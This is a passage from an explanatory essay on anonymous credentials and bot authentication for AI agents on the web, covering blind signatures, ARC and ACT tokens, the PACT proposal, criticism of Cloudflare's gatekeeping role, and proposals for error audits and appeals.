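where every result is the remainder after division by *n*. The agent divides by *r* and is left with *m*^*d*, an ordinary signature on *m*.

With *n* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7, *m* = 5 and *r* = 2, which are far too small to be secure, the agent sends 7, the issuer returns 28, and the agent halves this to get 14. The shop checks that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The issuer's records contain 7 and 28, while the shop's contain 5 and 14. Pooling these records would not help the issuer and shop match them, because other tokens could have produced the same 7 with a different *r*.

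The token proves that the issuer signed it, which the issuer should do only after a check by an attester it trusts. It does not prove that a person is present, since the shopper can pass the check and leave the rest to software. It also does not hide anything else the visitor reveals. If the agent logs in to the shopper's account, or visits twice from the same unusual IP address, the shop can link the visits without the token.

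A dishonest issuer could also give one user a unique signing key, which would make that user's tokens recognisable. To prevent this, clients need a way to check that everyone receives the same keys.

### Credentials with a limit

Basic tokens are a crude way to limit request rates. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains that each token adds about half a kilobyte of traffic, that a client cannot safely use the same token at two sites, and that nobody can cancel a single user's tokens after they are issued. If an agent receives 100 tokens and starts attacking a site with the second, it can still use the remaining 98.

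With a newer design, the Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), a client contacts the issuer once and can then make up to *N* unlinkable visits to each site that accepts the credential. In Cloudflare's tests, issuing a credential good for 1,000 uses took 1.35 milliseconds of server time, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens of an older type. But a site still cannot revoke an ARC before its limit runs out.

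Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) contain a hidden balance. The client proves that the balance is high enough with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a balance of 12, it proves that it knows the binary digits that represent the hidden total, 1100, without disclosing them. The server then deducts credits and issues a replacement credential without learning the balance. It can deduct more for suspicious requests or refuse to issue a replacement.

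This flexibility means each visit takes more computation. Checking an ACT took the server about 1.8 milliseconds, compared with 0.04 for a basic RSA token. In their current form, both new designs also require the issuer and the website to share a secret key. A credential issued by Cloudflare would therefore work only on sites behind Cloudflare, which is awkward for a system meant to be open. Cloudflare says that versions anyone can verify are possible, with more overhead.

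### Private Access Control Tokens

On 22 June 2026 Cloudflare announced that it was developing Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify. Mozilla describes a system with two kinds of organisation, "anchors" and "moderators". An anchor is a site that already has a relationship with the user, such as a VPN company that the user pays. It gives the user's browser an endorsement. A moderator sets rate limits for one or more sites. It accepts an endorsement and issues a credential with a hidden balance in return, learning only that the endorsement came from one of the anchors it trusts.

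The limit works because endorsements are scarce. An attacker who could easily create new identities would replace each blocked one. Getting a phone number, a subscription or an old account takes enough money or time to discourage this, and none of them requires approved hardware.

PACT is not designed to keep agents out. Schlesinger (2026) reports that a workshop group in May 2026 regarded AI agents in browsers as user agents, the same category as browsers themselves. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), the technical draft that followed in July, lets an agent present its user's credential. The moderator cannot tell from the credential whether the agent or the user is visiting, but the user's balance falls if the agent misbehaves. Cloudflare therefore promises too much when it says the tokens will "prove that a human is in the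 loop".

PACT was not yet live at the end of July, according to Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*.

### Limiting abuse without naming anyone

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes similar credentials for bots and describes their limits. A site could cap each bot's requests or admit only bots that meet some condition, such as belonging to a registered company. But it could not keep a list of banned bots or audit what a particular bot had done, because both require identifying individual bots.

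Anonymous credentials would help a shop facing thousands of password guesses, because each guess would use up part of a limited allowance. They would do almost nothing about the agent that posts abuse on a forum every few hours, because it stays under any reasonable rate limit. A moderator who learns the next day that a post was abusive could not find the credential that came with it, though the forum could still close the account. In the dispute over the $180 shoes, a credential would not show who placed the order or what the shopper had asked for.

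Having many anchors also weakens the limit. Schlesinger and colleagues give the total access of a malicious user as

*X* × *E*,

where *X* is the number of requests a credential allows before the moderator revokes it and *E* is the number of endorsements the user holds. A user with one endorsement and a limit of 100 can make 100 requests, while a user with six can make 600. Moderators can lower *X* to compensate, but this also restricts honest people who have only one endorsement.

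The trilemma can therefore be relaxed if accountability means restricting a visitor who misbehaves. A system like PACT could provide some degree of all three properties, though decentralisation would loosen the rate limit. If accountability means naming the responsible party, it conflicts directly with anonymity, however many issuers there are. Some cryptographic schemes let an appointed trustee reveal who signed a message, but visitors then have to trust the trustee. PACT's design rules this out because visitors are meant to stay anonymous even if anchors and moderators collude.

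### Objections to private gatekeepers

With both signatures and anonymous credentials, someone must still decide which signers or issuers to trust. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, an article for the Agent Community blog, calls signed requests the right foundation but objects to Cloudflare's role in approving the signers. At the time, applicants had to meet Cloudflare's policies and a minimum volume of traffic, and Cloudflare delisted services that became inactive. The traffic minimum is hardest on new agents, which need access to attract users and need users to generate traffic. Nemethi sees the vetting as both quality control for Cloudflare's customers and gatekeeping for everyone else.

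Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells protection against bots, has tested charging crawlers for access, and hosts agents itself. A critique on the technology blog rud.is (2026) argues that for such a company, deciding who counts as a real visitor is a product decision. There is no evidence here that Cloudflare favours its own agents, and it gives its own remote browser the lowest possible bot score. But stricter blocking makes paid access more valuable, whatever Cloudflare intends. Ingram, in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, sees virtually no chance that AI companies will widely adopt such payments. If that is right, charging crawlers for access will often have the same effect as blocking them.

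An article in Tech Policy Press warns that large AI companies will buy the access they need while academic researchers and start-ups go without, and that small websites will lack the bargaining power to sell their content.

The critique on rud.is extends the concern to PACT. It predicts a "ratchet" in which tokens begin as a way to skip a CAPTCHA, but as more visitors carry them, each site has reason to treat visitors without one a little more harshly. Eventually visitors need a token, although nobody decided to require one. Web archives, security scanners, feed readers and people with unusual browsers might have no anchor to vouch for them. The critique also expects a market in tokens, which issuers would fight by tying tokens to approved hardware.

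Mozilla responds that people without an endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account, so the web would be no worse for them than it is now. That is true only if sites keep those alternatives. Mozilla also writes that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people, which would give sites a good reason to drop CAPTCHAs.

PACT's privacy protection may also encourage concentration among anchors. Because a moderator cannot see which anchor vouched for a visitor, it must give every newcomer the same starting balance, which Mozilla expects it to base on the weakest anchor it accepts. A moderator that dropped small or unfamiliar anchors could give other newcomers a larger balance. Mozilla proposes that moderators measure the abuse linked to each anchor in aggregate, so that new anchors can prove themselves. In the July draft, the section on this feedback was still a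 "TODO".

### The intermediaries' replies

Cloudflare accepts part of the criticism. It warns that infrastructure built for proving properties can be used to require them, and says that no single gatekeeper should control participation. It responds that sites already restrict access by blocking shared proxies and demanding logins, and that explicitly requesting a proof is better than secret fingerprinting. This is a good argument for anonymous credentials, but it does not establish who should issue them.

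Cloudflare and its partners also point to open standards. The IETF and the W3C, the main standards body for web browsers, let outsiders take part in the technical work, and anyone could host one of Cloudflare's proposed registries of agents. These measures make it easier for several CDNs to recognise a developer, but no CDN has to admit the developer's agent, and a registry is of little use if the largest CDNs ignore it.

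Website owners have the final choice, since they can override Cloudflare's settings and, under PACT, could choose a different moderator. However, many will keep the defaults, and an owner who never hears from blocked visitors has little reason to look for mistakes.

### The comparison with web certificates

Cloudflare's closest precedent for a solution is the system of web certificates, which lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. The certificate authorities that issue them are mostly private companies, and a dishonest one could help an impostor pose as a bank. Browser makers control this risk by deciding which authorities their browsers trust. They require regular outside audits, and major browsers reject certificates that do not appear in public logs. Domain owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop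 trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established authority, after repeated compliance failures.

| | Certificate authorities | Intermediaries that identify agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | Browser makers and industry bodies | Mostly each intermediary |
| Public record | Logs of certificates | Directories of verified bots, but no record of people wrongly blocked |
| Outside checks | Regular audits | No common requirement |
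| Main sanction | Browsers stop trusting the authority | Customers leave |

Rescorla and Barnes suggest that anchors could work similarly, with many independent issuers meeting common requirements. Schlesinger and colleagues also recommend public logs or similar tools to check that anchors and moderators show everyone the same keys and settings.

The comparison works less well for bot detection. A domain's owner can see a false certificate in a log and be certain that it is false, whereas a bot score is an estimate about one visit, and publishing a mistaken one could compromise the visitor's privacy. No outside company can cut off a careless intermediary the way a browser maker can cut off a careless certificate authority. The people harmed by a false block are not the intermediary's customers, so they cannot take their business elsewhere.

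### Error rates, audits and appeals

Publishing error rates would be the most useful first step. The rates should be measured on visitors known to be human and reported separately for the groups that detectors are most likely to misjudge, such as Tor users and people with assistive tools. The shop's threshold for blocking requires about 2,800 error-free sessions per group, so testing ten groups would take about 28,000. A large CDN could manage that, though it would be a lot for a university.

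Intermediaries should not evaluate their own systems, so an outside auditor would need to send traffic from known people and known agents through the live system. The auditor would also need confidential access to the system's decisions, because some detections produce no visible response. Publishing the detection rules would help agent operators evade them, but an auditor could inspect the rules without making them public. The auditor would have to repeat the tests as the detection models change.

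Giving operators notice and a chance to appeal could be fairly simple. Before removing a service from its verified list, an intermediary could state the rule it believes the service broke, provide sample requests, and allow time for a reply, unless an attack is in progress. Someone outside the team that made the decision should hear the appeal. In the Perplexity dispute, this process might have established whether the millions of contested requests came from Perplexity or from other Browserbase customers.

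Individual visitors are harder to protect. A block page can give a reference number and a way to report a mistake, but bots can file reports too, and asking for proof of identity would not help someone who wants to stay anonymous. Another way to complete the task may help such a person more than a formal appeal. Neither remedy works against hidden measures such as slowdowns or false prices, because the visitor never learns of the decision.

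Cloudflare's planned trust bands for verified bots would make its judgments of operators more visible, but they would not reveal its mistakes about people. If PACT succeeds, browser makers could press for more transparency, because browsers would carry the credentials and their makers could withhold them from moderators that reject audits. Browser makers would not have this leverage over ordinary bot scores, which don't require the browser's cooperation. The leverage would also give more power to Google and Microsoft, which both make browsers and sell AI agents.
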